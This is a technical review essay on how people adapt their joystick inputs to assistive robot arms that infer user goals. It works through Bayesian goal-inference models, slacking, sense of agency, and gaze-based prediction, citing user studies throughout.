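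The loss of effort follows if people minimize effort as well as error. Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues showed in *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort* that people's adaptation fits a process that reduces a weighted sum of the two, one movement at a time. In *Computational neurorehabilitation*, this cost is a sum of squares, which can be written as w₁ × error² + w₂ × effort². If the person lowers it with a small adjustment of size η after each movement, the result is the rule above, with f = 1 − 2ηw₂ and c = 2ηw₁/K. If w₂ were zero, f would be 1 and people would keep up their effort even when the error was gone.

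*Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) reports that people left the lifting to the robot in a study of 11 people who had had a stroke. An exoskeleton helped them move an arm back and forth between two targets, and learned from their errors how much support to give. In a version where the support did not fade when errors were small, the robot's force slowly rose until it carried nearly the whole weight of the arm, even when people were told to move actively from the start. This happened with mildly impaired people as well as severely impaired ones, although the mildly impaired people could lift much more by themselves. When the support was set to fade whenever errors were small, people did more of the lifting and the average error stayed under two centimetres.

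In this situation, the person and the robot both reduce their effort over time, and whichever does so more slowly ends up doing the work. Emken and colleagues showed that, to help only as much as needed, the robot has to reduce its force faster than the person does. With their settings, the robot would keep about 40% of its force from one step to the next if there were no error, while the person keeps 76%. This suits therapy, where patients need to practise, but someone who wants to eat with a robot arm usually has the arm in order to do less work.

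### How well slacking explains joystick use

People do not always slack, even in rehabilitation. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* reports that neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on an exoskeleton that helped lift the foot while walking. The paper suggests that visual feedback may have kept the stroke survivors motivated, and that the final block of 50 assisted steps may have been too short for the healthy group, who mostly had no such feedback. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the treadmill values, which would remove about 94% of the effort in ten steps if the error were zero. But the exoskeleton was fairly soft, so it may have left errors that kept renewing people's effort.

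People also differ widely. In Emken and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the gain c was as large as its average, so the numerical example describes an average and not any particular person. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013), a review of computational models, describes a study of nine stroke survivors in which only the least impaired showed a significant slacking effect. That study separated the effect of the robot's help from the ordinary loss of effort between attempts, while the simpler rule combines both in f. Help may also reduce effort more slowly, through motivation. In *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, too much help makes a task less challenging, which lowers motivation and then effort.

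The rule describes the force a person's limb exerts while a robot physically moves it towards a known target, so applying it to a joystick is an extrapolation. A joystick user exerts little force and may be choosing between several goals. If "error" means the gap between the motion the person wants and the motion they see, the rule still makes the plausible prediction that input will fade along directions the robot handles well and continue along those it gets wrong. This fits the user who gave no input along X but corrected the robot along the other axes.

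The timing fits slacking less well, because slacking should appear as a gradual decline, and that person gave no X input in any recorded trial with hindsight optimisation. They may have stopped during training or decided to leave that direction to the robot. The bubble players also described decisions, such as giving up on accuracy. Slacking is probably a better explanation for a push that gradually weakens than for an axis that a person leaves out.

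### Why people keep some of the steering

People might do more of the work than they have to because they want to keep their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) examines this possible reason. In the study, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects, and the robot already had the goal. A blending formula set the arm's direction, with α as the robot's share, while the joystick set its speed. The arm stopped if the person let go. So even at α = 1, people had to keep pushing the joystick, though they could push it in any direction.

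In the first part, Collier and colleagues set α without telling participants its value. As α rose, people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Participants could generally notice differences in α of 0.2 or more. The gripper's path tended to be longer, and so less efficient, when people felt more in control (r = 0.52). In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly direct and the agency score was still above neutral, so efficiency and a sense of control don't always conflict.

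Participants then chose α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during each grasp. One task was to grasp a tall bottle, and a harder one was to take a golf ball off a tee. Collier and colleagues told participants that speed didn't matter. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and at 0 in 4.7%.

The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two-thirds of trials nobody turned it during the task, so most people's apparent preference for sharing control about equally may not be a real one. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the results, and think using the dial while steering may have been too demanding. Among the trials at the two ends of the dial, nearly full robot control was about four times as common as no robot control. The study shows that more help lowered people's sense of agency.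 It gives weaker evidence that they turned down help for that reason, because it doesn't connect each person's agency scores with their dial settings.

The loss of agency also seems to depend on more than how much work the robot does. Wolbrecht and colleagues' patients said they felt in control, which the researchers attribute to the softness of the exoskeleton. The exoskeleton was also helping them follow a target they were already trying to follow. Collier and colleagues found lower agency scores when the angle between the person's command and the arm's motion was larger. People may therefore be willing to leave much of the work to a robot that moves the way they are pushing, but still resist one that takes a different path. This would fit the grasping study, in which people felt clearly less in control with hindsight optimisation but disagreed less about whether the robot did what they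 wanted.

Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently from their participants. They cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but those who steered manually were more satisfied on average at the end.

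## Doing more: exaggerated, opposing and exploratory inputs

People can also respond to a robot's help by steering more than they would without it. Exaggeration means giving a larger or more distinctive command than the motion needs, so that the robot infers the goal correctly. Opposition means pushing to cancel a motion the robot is making. Compensation means aiming away from the intended path to offset the contribution the person expects from the robot. Exploration means steering to learn how the robot responds.

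### One push, four purposes

These definitions depend on what the person is trying to do, so a joystick recording alone isn't enough to tell the behaviours apart. Suppose the gripper is halfway between the cup on the left and the bowl on the right, level with both, and the robot's share of control is 0.5. The person pushes the stick fully to the left.

A person who pushes fully toward the cup may be exaggerating to make their goal clearer to the robot. Half a push would bring the gripper to the cup soon enough, but with β = 1 it would raise the robot's belief that the cup is the goal from 0.5 to only 0.65. A full push would raise it to 0.77.

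If the robot is already moving toward the bowl at full speed, the same push is probably meant to oppose it. Half the robot's rightward speed and half the person's leftward speed cancel, so the arm stops.

If the robot is pulling to the right at half speed, a full push to the left moves the gripper left at a quarter of full speed. Someone who pushes this hard because they expect the pull and want to approach the cup at that slow speed is compensating. A newcomer may push left just to see what happens, before trying to reach the cup.

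Under the Boltzmann formula, each of the four pushes multiplies the odds that the goal is the cup rather than the bowl by 3.3, regardless of what the robot is doing or why the person is pushing.

A single input can also move an object and communicate at the same time. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* gives the example of two people carrying a sofa towards a staircase. The one walking forwards lifts the sofa higher than necessary, which also warns the one walking backwards about the stairs.

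Researchers could tell the four behaviours apart by changing the situation. Exaggeration should fade once the person can see that the robot has the right goal, and opposition should end when the unwanted motion ends. If the experimenter secretly switches off the help, a person who has learned to compensate will at first push too far. Exploration should become rarer as the person learns.

Studies of shared autonomy rarely make such comparisons. They usually measure workload, tracking error, effort, success and completion time, according to Hagenow and colleagues. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* counts "corrective inputs" but defines them as switches in the robot's predicted goal. A person could cause a switch by opposing the robot, exploring or changing their mind.

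### Evidence that people exaggerate

People exaggerate their movements to help others understand them. The review *Joint Action* describes experiments in which a "leader" knows something about a shared task that a "follower" has to work out from the leader's movements. Leaders made higher movements so that followers could recognise the target more easily. To show where a grasp would end, they exaggerated the height of the wrist and how wide they opened the hand.

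A person steering a robot has a similar reason to exaggerate. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, point out that the robot's prediction directly affects the user. If the prediction is wrong, the robot fails to help and may get in the way, so users have an incentive to make their goal obvious.

There are very few direct measurements of exaggeration in teleoperation, and the clearest come from this paper. Four novices steered a robot arm towards one of two objects by moving their own arms, which a camera system tracked. They first did six reaches normally. The researchers then trained them, asking them to help the robot predict the goal, and the robot displayed its current guess and the probability it assigned to that guess. Training began with a simple drawing task, where they built a path point by point and saw that bending it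 to the outer side of the goal increased the robot's confidence. After training, they repeated the six reaches.

The researchers scored the robot's prediction for each reach from −1 (confident and wrong) through 0 (uncertain) to 1 (confident and right). The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27 (p = 0.002). After training, the paths bulged outwards, as they had in the drawing task, which suggests that participants deliberately changed the shape of their movements and didn't just steer better.

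Dragan and colleagues suspected that the gain was small because the robot's arm bends differently from a human arm, which made the exaggerated paths hard to produce. Four new people therefore did the same with a simulated robot whose arm matched their own. Their average rose from 0.21 to 0.42, a significantly larger improvement.

These results show that people can exaggerate for a robot, but not that they do so without being asked. All eight participants were told to make their goal clear and saw the robot's predictions during training. Many assistive arms don't display their predictions, so a user would have to guess which movements would help the robot infer their goal. More recent work on making intentions readable often studies how robots can convey theirs to people. Liu and colleagues, for instance, exaggerate the robot's motion so that the person can infer the robot's beliefs.

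### Pushing against unwanted help

Opposition is easier to observe, because researchers can arrange for the robot to be wrong. In their 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa assigned each person the farther of two objects, and the robot predicted the nearer one until the person's input came closer to the assigned one. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer with wrong help than with right help. When the robot moved confidently towards the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence, so it began to follow them. Their opposition therefore also informed the robot, whether or not they meant it to. Because the researchers knew both the person's goal and the robot's, we can be fairly sure that these inputs were opposition. This is less certain for the users who pushed against hindsight optimisation, because they may have disliked the robot's path rather than its goal.

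People can also overcome misplaced help without knowing in advance which way it will push. In *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2015), 14 people inserted a virtual welding tool into a tube 30 millimetres wide. A motorised handle guided their hands along a path, which in some trials ran 7.5 or 17.5 millimetres too high or too low. The offsets came in random order, so people couldn't predict them.

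The whole task took longer with the path 17.5 millimetres off than with accurate guidance, by 9.3 seconds in one direction and 3.6 seconds in the other. People also turned their hands more while inserting the tool, by a total of 143 and 57 degrees respectively. The smaller offset made no significant difference to the time in one direction. The tool tended to jam in the tube, which probably accounts for much of the delay.

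Because the size and direction of the offset changed at random, people could not have learned one correction and applied it from the start of each trial. They saw the task only from above, which hid the offset, so they presumably corrected the error by feel during the trial. They may still have learned a general way of dealing with bad guidance, such as letting the tube itself guide the tool.

### Picking up cups with help aimed elsewhere

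Aronson and Short tested more of this with a real robot arm on a table in a public walkway. They invited passersby to use the arm to pick up one of two cups full of candy, which participants kept if they succeeded. Over six and a half hours, 35 people took part. The researchers discarded five sessions because of problems with the data or the procedure, leaving 30 people, 26 of them students.

The gripper started above the cups, pointing down, and people steered it horizontally with a joystick. Pressing a button made the gripper descend steadily while they kept steering. It closed at a fixed height, whether or not a cup was underneath.

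The robot inferred a goal from the inputs and moved towards it as usual, but neither cup was among the goals it could infer. Those goals were three arbitrary points forming a triangle around the cups, so the assistance drew the gripper away from both cups. Aronson and Short reasoned that people who steered as if the arm simply obeyed them would find the task very difficult, so success would show that people had adapted.

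Everyone made four attempts at a baseline level, without a practice period, and then four more at a level based on those results. People with zero or one success moved to an easier level, those with two stayed at the baseline, and those with three or four moved to a harder one. The levels differed in the robot's share of control, α, and in overall speed. The triangle also pointed the opposite way in the second set.

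| Attempts | Robot's share (α) | Speed compared with baseline | People | Successes | Average time of successful attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First set, baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Second set, easier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Second set, baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Second set, harder | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

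In the first set, 23 of the 30 people picked up a cup at least once, and everyone had done so by the end. The best participant succeeded seven times out of eight. The better players got the harder level in the second set, so the success rates there don't measure the effect of difficulty.

To see whether people learned, Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each set with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, thirteen had the same number and four had one fewer. The average gain was 0.3 successes per person (p < 0.03).

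Several participants said afterwards that they had brought the gripper to rest above a cup before starting the descent, so they would need to steer very little on the way down. One said they had positioned it well enough to leave the joystick alone, even though the arm shifted as it descended. Aronson and Short interpret this as people finding stable points, where the arm stayed put because the robot's pulls towards its false goals balanced. These points arose from the combination of the arm and the assistance, not from the researchers' design.

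Others reported exploring, including one participant who began by "moving the arm around with the joystick" to understand how it responded. A robot that treats every input as aimed at a goal will misinterpret such movements, and Aronson and Short note that this can completely derail some assistance systems.

Exploration is probably common among beginners. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, observe that beginners must learn by trial and error which inputs the robot associates with each task. Their robot exaggerates its own motion to demonstrate efficient inputs, and in a user study this reduced the time people spent steering.

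### Assistance as part of the machine

Aronson and Short propose describing the assistance as part of the machine that the user controls, instead of the usual description, in which it infers what the user wants and acts on the user's behalf. Without assistance, the machine is an arm that moves when the joystick moves. Assistance adds a belief about the user's goal, which changes with every input according to Bayes' rule and in turn moves the arm. The user sees only how the whole machine behaves and learns to control that. From this view, exploring the machine, aiming off and resting the gripper at a balance point are ordinary ways of using it.

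In their control-theoretic paper, Aronson and Short work out how such a machine behaves when the gripper moves through free space. Let g be the position of a goal and x the position of the gripper. Under the dot-product value from earlier, the best motion for goal g points along g − x. Averaging over the belief gives

Σ_g b(g) (g − x) = m − x, where m = Σ_g b(g) g.

The point m is the average position of the goals, each weighted by its probability. If the robot has full control and its velocity is proportional to m − x, the gripper moves towards m, slows as it gets closer and stops there. In control theory, m is the set point, the state the system returns to on its own. Until the belief is certain, m usually lies between the objects, where there may be nothing.

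The user's inputs affect m only through the belief. Each input u multiplies the weight of goal g by exp(β u·(g − x)). This is slightly simplified, because it leaves out the sum over possible inputs, which differs between goals at unequal distances. The part of the exponent that contains x is the same for every goal and cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. If the robot started with equal beliefs, this leaves

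b(g) ∝ exp(β U·g),

where U is the sum of all the inputs so far. Pushing the stick adds to U, which changes the belief, which moves m, and the gripper follows. The user steers the arm at one remove. (Because U keeps growing while the person pushes, the robot's confidence can build up over time.)

The probabilities are never negative and add up to one, so m always lies in the convex hull of the goals, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all of them. With two goals this region is the line between them, and with three it is a triangle. Under pure assistance (α = 1) the gripper always heads for a point in this region, so once inside, it can't leave, whatever the user does with the joystick.

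### A table with three objects

Suppose the cup is at (−0.6, 0.8), the bowl at (0.6, 0.8) and a jug farther back at (0, 1.4). The gripper starts at the origin, β is 1, and the robot has full control and initially assigns each object the same probability of being the goal. If the person doesn't touch the joystick, the gripper moves to (0, 1.0), the middle of the triangle formed by the three objects, and stops. Full pushes to the left then have the following effect.

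| Pushes to the left | Belief in the cup | Belief in the bowl | Belief in the jug | Where the gripper settles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, 1.00) |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | (−0.23, 0.98) |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.22 | (−0.39, 0.93) |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | (−0.57, 0.83) |

Inside the triangle, this can feel a bit like ordinary steering, because the gripper goes left when the stick goes left and stays put when the person lets go. But the same push has less effect as the gripper gets closer to the cup, and the person cannot push it past the cup.

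Suppose the person wants a spoon at (0, 0.5), which is in front of all three objects and not on the robot's list. The gripper passes over the spoon on its way to the triangle, but the person can't make it stop there. If they later pull the stick back, the jug becomes less probable and the gripper retreats towards (0, 0.8), halfway between the cup and the bowl, but it gets no closer to the spoon than that, however long they pull.

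Sharing control makes the spoon reachable. If the arm executes α(m − x) + (1 − α)u, it comes to rest where the two parts cancel, at

x = m + u (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.5, a person who holds the stick back at 0.3 of its full range will eventually bring m to (0, 0.8) and the gripper to (0, 0.5), right above the spoon. They have to keep holding the stick there, because the gripper drifts back to m when they let go. This is compensation, and the robot will have inferred from it that the person wants either the cup or the bowl. With α = 0.8, even a full backward pull extends the reach only 0.25 beyond the triangle, so the gripper stops just short of the spoon.

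This limit is compatible with a theorem in Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 paper, which shows that under blending, except in some contrived cases, the user can always find an input that moves the arm from its current position. This doesn't guarantee that the user can move the arm to every position or keep it there.

None of these results depends on a model of the user. The boundary of the triangle is the same for beginners and experts, and for people who exaggerate their inputs or let go. Before running a user study, designers can check whether the arm can reach a place that isn't on its list, where it will come to rest and how fast it will react if the person changes their mind. They also avoid the circular problem of fitting assistance to users who are adapting to it.

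The analysis can't predict what people will do. It identifies the push that would hold the gripper above the spoon, but not whether a person will find that push, how long it will take or whether they will give up first. It also can't determine which goal an input reveals, because that requires an assumption about how people choose their inputs. The exact formulas apply only to simple motion without obstacles or wrist rotation.

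### Whether the cup study shows adaptation

A designer can use this model to calculate what would happen with any imagined user, and so can check Aronson and Short's argument that people who picked up the cups must have adapted. The imagined user here never adapts and always pushes straight towards the cup, harder when the gripper is farther away and not at all when it is above the cup. As in the experiment, the cup is inside the triangle but isn't on the robot's list.

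As long as the gripper is to the left of the cup, this person pushes right, so m keeps moving right. It stops moving only when the stick is centred, which happens only when the gripper is above the cup. The cup is therefore the only place where everything can come to rest. For small distances e from the cup along one direction, the motion follows

e″ + (α + (1 − α)k) e′ + αkc e = 0,

where each prime mark stands for a rate of change over time, k is how strongly the person pushes for a given distance and c is how far m moves for each unit of accumulated input. This is the equation of a damped spring, so the gripper settles on the cup, perhaps after swinging past it a few times. It does so even under pure assistance.

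A person with a fixed rule can therefore overcome help aimed at the wrong goals, even without knowing that the robot is helping. The calculation assumes that the person reacts instantly, and a real person's delay could keep the gripper swinging. The robot in the experiment also scaled its command to a constant strength, whereas the formula lets the command weaken near m. But the experiment had the same feedback loop, in which pushes towards a cup shifted the robot's belief towards the false goals on that side. This shift must have mattered at the harder level, because the person's full push counted for 0.2 and the robot's command for 0.8, so nobody could have succeeded by overpowering a robot that kept pulling the other way.

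So success alone is weak evidence of adaptation. The reported strategies are somewhat better evidence. Someone who only pushed towards the cup would not have started by moving the arm around to see how it responded. Hovering is more ambiguous, because lining up the gripper before dropping it also makes sense in an ordinary claw machine. It suggests adaptation mainly if people looked for places where the pulls balanced, and it's not clear how many did.

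The improvement within sets suggests that something about people's steering changed, but it may have been their general skill. They had no practice beforehand, so they were also learning to use the joystick, judge where the gripper was and time the descent. Nobody did the task without the misdirected help, so there is no way to tell how much they would have improved anyway. Many had also watched others play before their own turn.

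The nine people who stayed at the baseline level provide a rough check. Each succeeded exactly twice in the first set, for a total of 18, and together they succeeded 16 times in the second. Better joystick skills should have raised the total, while a learned correction for the first triangle should have lowered it, because the second triangle pointed the other way. With so few people, it's possible that both effects were present and cancelled out, or that neither was present.

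Aronson and Short say the cup study is best understood as showing that people can override conflicting help, not as a precise account of how they adapt. Their bubble game is stronger evidence of adaptation because the same people played it with and without help. The cup study could have made a similar comparison by secretly switching off the false goals for a few attempts. People who had learned to aim to one side of the cup would have missed on that side at first, while people who were pushing straight towards it would have found the task easier immediately.

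## What changed inputs do to the robot's belief

A small example shows how far each kind of changed input shifts the robot's belief. The gripper is in front of two objects. A is 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and B is 45 degrees to the right, and both are far enough away that a few steps hardly change these directions. The person wants B. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each object and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Q is the component of the input that points towards the goal, so a full push straight at B gives Q_B = 1. It gives Q_A = 0, because A lies at a right angle to the push.

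The calculation is simplest in log-odds, L = ln(b(B)/b(A)). L is zero when the belief is even and positive when B is more probable, and b(B) = 1/(1 + e^−L) turns it back into a probability. In this form, the Bayesian update is an addition. Each step adds

β(Q_B − Q_A)

to L. The sums over possible inputs are the same for both objects here, so they cancel.

### Five ways to steer towards the same object

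The table shows five people who all want B, after three equal steps each.

| What the person does | Input (right, ahead) | Q_B | Q_A | L after three steps | Belief in B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushes fully at B | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Pushes hard to the right | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.71 | −0.71 | 4.24 | 0.99 |
| Pushes lightly to the right | (0.20, 0.00) | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
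| Does nothing | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Brakes at half strength | (−0.35, −0.35) | −0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 0.18 |

The first person steers as the formula expects, so 0.95 is the yardstick for the others.

The hard push to the right can make the robot overconfident. If the person is exaggerating, a belief of 0.99 in B is correct, and the only harm is that it takes longer to reverse. But a newcomer who pushes right just to see what happens produces the same 0.99 without having expressed a goal. Repetition also inflates the belief. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) states the usual assumption that, given the goal and the state, an input does not depend on earlier inputs. A robot that assumes this treats one decision to hold the stick for three steps as three independent pieces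 of evidence. If it counted the hard push only once, its belief in B would be 0.80.

The light push and the lack of input give the robot less evidence about the goal, and how much less depends on which part of the motion the person leaves out. Both objects lie ahead, so pushing forward never changes L. The belief still reaches 0.95 if the person leaves the forward motion to the robot and gives only the sideways part of a full push, (0.71, 0), but it stays at 0.50 if they leave out the sideways part.

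People may tend to keep giving the input that helps the robot infer their goal. Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018), in *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, recorded people using a joystick to steer a robot arm's fork towards one of three bites of food. Without help, people spread their input fairly evenly over the arm's directions of motion. With hindsight optimisation, they gave nearly all of it in the horizontal plane, because the robot handled most of the height and rotation. People chose a bite by steering horizontally, so the robot probably lost little evidence about their goal.

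In this example, giving no input leaves the belief unchanged only because Q ignores distance. In the version that Aronson and Short use, Q grows with the distance to the goal, so under the formula, a person with a distant goal should push more decisively. Suppose the stick has eight directions and a centre position, and the objects are one and two units away. Three steps without input then raise the belief in the nearer object from 0.5 to 0.84, even if the person is just waiting for help.

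When a person who wants B pulls back because the robot is approaching it too fast, the formula counts this braking as evidence that they want A. A robot with an even belief would have little reason to rush towards B, so in practice the braking would start from a higher belief in B. From 0.95, three steps of braking lower it to 0.82, and six bring it back to 0.5. The error arises because the formula leaves out the gripper's speed. If Q_B were lower when the gripper approached B too fast, braking would be a sensible input for someone who wants B, and the robot could count it as evidence for B.

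### How belief, help and input affect each other

These errors in the belief also affect how the robot helps. According to the analysis in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and many systems follow a similar rule. The belief therefore determines the help, which affects the person's next input, which changes the belief again.

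The person's inputs can correct some errors in this loop. Suppose the robot has a belief of 0.95 in A and heads towards it, so L = −3. The person sees the arm going the wrong way and pushes towards B. Each full push adds 1 to L, so after three the belief is even again. Dragan and Srinivasa observed this kind of recovery when their robot moved confidently towards the wrong object. For this to happen, the person must notice the mistake and respond with an input that points more towards the right goal than the wrong one.

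Waiting doesn't meet this requirement. If the robot starts to help only when its belief reaches 0.8, a person who pushes fully at B gets help after two steps, and one who pushes lightly to the right gets it after five. A person who expects the robot to do the work and gives no input never gets help, because the robot has no evidence to raise its belief to 0.8.

An error also persists if the right goal is not on the robot's list. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) gives the example of a person who wants to open a drawer when the robot's list contains only a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad is next to the drawer, so the person's first inputs fit the notepad well and the robot moves in a useful direction. By the time the person turns towards the drawer, the robot is convinced that they want the notepad, so it resists and the arm gets stuck. Steering towards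 the drawer would correct the error if the drawer were on the list, but here the inputs can only shift the robot's belief between the notepad and the tape.

Braking can make the belief settle at a value that reflects the person's preferred speed rather than their goal. Suppose the robot always heads for the more probable object, and its share of control equals its belief in that object. If that object is B and the stick is centred, the gripper approaches B at a fraction b(B) of full speed. A person who wants to approach at 0.8 of full speed pushes when the gripper is slower than that and brakes when it is faster. Pushing raises the belief and braking lowers it, so the belief settles at 0.8 however obvious the goal has been. If the person wants to approach at 0.4 of full speed, they keep braking until the belief in B drops below 0.5 and the robot turns towards A. They then push back towards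 B, the belief rises above 0.5, and the cycle starts again.

### Confidence without a limit

How long a correction takes depends on how much evidence the robot has already collected. Aronson and Short show this by taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule:

new log b(g) = old log b(g) + log p(u | x, g) − log Z.

Subtracting the equation for A from the one for B removes Z and leaves

new L = old L + β(Q_B − Q_A).

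This equation has no term that returns L towards zero. Control engineers call such a system a pure integrator because it only adds up its inputs, so a constant input makes L grow without limit. After 20 full pushes towards B, L is 20 and the belief in A is about two in a billion. If the person then decides they want A, each full push towards A subtracts 1, so they need 20 pushes to bring the belief back to 50%.

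The delay grows with the time spent steering towards the first object. Someone who has steered towards B for four seconds has to steer towards A for about four seconds before the robot changes its prediction. Aronson and Short point out that the original method assumes people don't change their goals, so in theory this problem never arises. But people who explore or compensate can give the robot the same false confidence while wanting one object throughout.

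As a repair, they propose multiplying the old log-probabilities by a retention factor k between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence:

new L = k × old L + β(Q_B − Q_A).

With k = 0.9, L after 20 full pushes at B is

(1 − 0.9²⁰)/(1 − 0.9) = 8.8

instead of 20. It can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which still corresponds to a belief above 0.9999. After n full pushes at A,

L = 18.8 × 0.9ⁿ − 10,

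which reaches zero at n = 6. The person needs about 6 pushes to change the robot's prediction instead of 20.

### What forgetting costs a person who relies on the robot

The retention factor also shrinks L when there is no new input, by 10% at every step, so L halves about every 7 steps. Suppose a person brings the belief in B to 0.95 and then lets go, satisfied that the robot has inferred the right goal. The belief falls to 0.81 after 7 steps without input, 0.67 after 14 and 0.58 after 21. A robot that helps only while its belief is above 0.8 would stop helping at the eighth step. The person would then have to push again, even though the robot was right.

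A different k doesn't avoid this cost.

| Retention factor k | Pushes needed to undo 20 | Silent steps until L halves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | never |
| 0.95 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

When k is below 1 and the first push has lasted long enough for L to level off, the two numbers are exactly equal, because both are the n for which kⁿ = 1/2. A robot that lets people change their minds within three steps therefore also loses half its log-odds after three steps without input.

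The designer could apply the retention factor only while the person is steering, so that the belief stays the same when they give no input. This suits someone who is deferring to the robot, but it also preserves the belief when the person has stopped paying attention or has changed their mind without steering.

People with motor impairments often stop giving input because they are tired or need to switch modes. In *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath (2022) argues that without useful input, the robot's belief should return to equal probability for every goal, or to whatever the task makes likely in advance. Gopinath's method does this at an adjustable rate. In 500 simulated trials, it identified the right goal 87.5% of the time, about the same as a standard Bayesian update (87.4%) and far better than a simpler predictor (59.2%).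 Those scores exclude periods without input, so they don't show which treatment of silence is best. Earlier input is just as informative after a pause if the goal hasn't changed, so forgetting it makes sense only to the extent that goals change during pauses.

The Bayesian update in that comparison can also discount older inputs, because it includes a probability that the goal changes between steps. If this probability is 5% in the example with A and B, three pushes toward one goal are enough to undo 20 toward the other. But 7 steps without input lower a belief of 0.95 to 0.72, a larger drop than with k = 0.9. Aronson and Short mention another option, a term that responds to changes in the person's input, and leave testing such adjustments to future user studies.

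### Different people behind the same input

Better bookkeeping can't recover a goal that the inputs don't reveal. A simple model shows what a joystick recording leaves open. Let e be the share of the necessary effort that a person is willing to make, and τ the share of the motion that they trust the robot to supply. Their sideways input is then

e × (1 − τ) × the full sideways push towards their goal.

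A light push of 0.2 to the right could come from a reluctant person who expects no help (e = 0.2, τ = 0), an energetic one who expects the robot to do most of the work (e = 1, τ = 0.8), or someone in between (e = 0.4, τ = 0.5), because the recording shows only the product e(1 − τ). If the stick controls only sideways motion, the push could also come from a person who wants A and is braking gently because the robot is moving left too fast. A lack of input is even less informative, since it fits anyone who won't make an effort (e = 0) or who trusts the robot completely (τ = 1), whichever object they want.

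Trust, too, has more than one component. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked people in an online survey whether they would hand over control to a simulated drone. Their decisions depended on what they thought the drone could do and what it intended, as well as on their overall trust. By analogy, a person might keep steering an arm because they doubt its skill, or because they doubt that it has identified the right object.

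A designer might compensate for light steering by raising β. With β = 5, a push of 0.2 to the right has the same effect on the belief as a full push with β = 1. This works if the person always steers lightly. If they steer lightly only when they expect help, their inputs will shift the robot's belief far too much whenever they stop expecting it.

Unassisted trials distinguish people who push weakly because they are reluctant to exert effort from those who do so because they trust the robot to do the rest. Without help, the reluctant person still pushes at 0.2, while the trusting person pushes fully. People have to know that the help is off, however, and these trials tire the people who need help most. Varying the assistance is less demanding. If the robot's share of the motion falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and people have time to learn this, the trusting person's push rises from 0.2 to 0.5, while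 the reluctant person's stays at 0.2. Neither method identifies the goal of someone who never gives any input.

Eye movements can provide separate evidence about the goal. In the feeding recordings, people glanced at the bite they wanted before first moving the arm in 76% of trials, but before only 13 to 14% of later joystick movements. Only 36% of trials yielded gaze data of sufficient quality, which Aronson and colleagues attribute partly to an eye tracker that fitted some people poorly.

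Later work used gaze to predict goals. Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021), in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, found that gaze predicted goals better than joystick input did. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, then built a system that used both. Joystick input predicted goals well when people followed the usual noisily rational model, but less well when they had to switch modes. Adding gaze gave earlier predictions and better assistance, but assistance based on gaze alone performed poorly.

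Gaze might also help to interpret silence. *Eye gaze for assistive manipulation* (2020), also by Aronson and Admoni, proposes using people's eye movements to detect when they believe something is wrong with the robot's behaviour. This could show whether a silent user is satisfied or worried. But people look at things for many reasons, and *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) still describes timely and accurate prediction from natural gaze as a major challenge. Gaze also depends on the assistance. In the feeding study, a program could tell with 83% accuracy, from one-second stretches of eye movement, whether people were steering alone or watching a fully autonomous robot. A gaze model fitted to people steering alone may therefore be inaccurate when the robot helps, just as a joystick model is.

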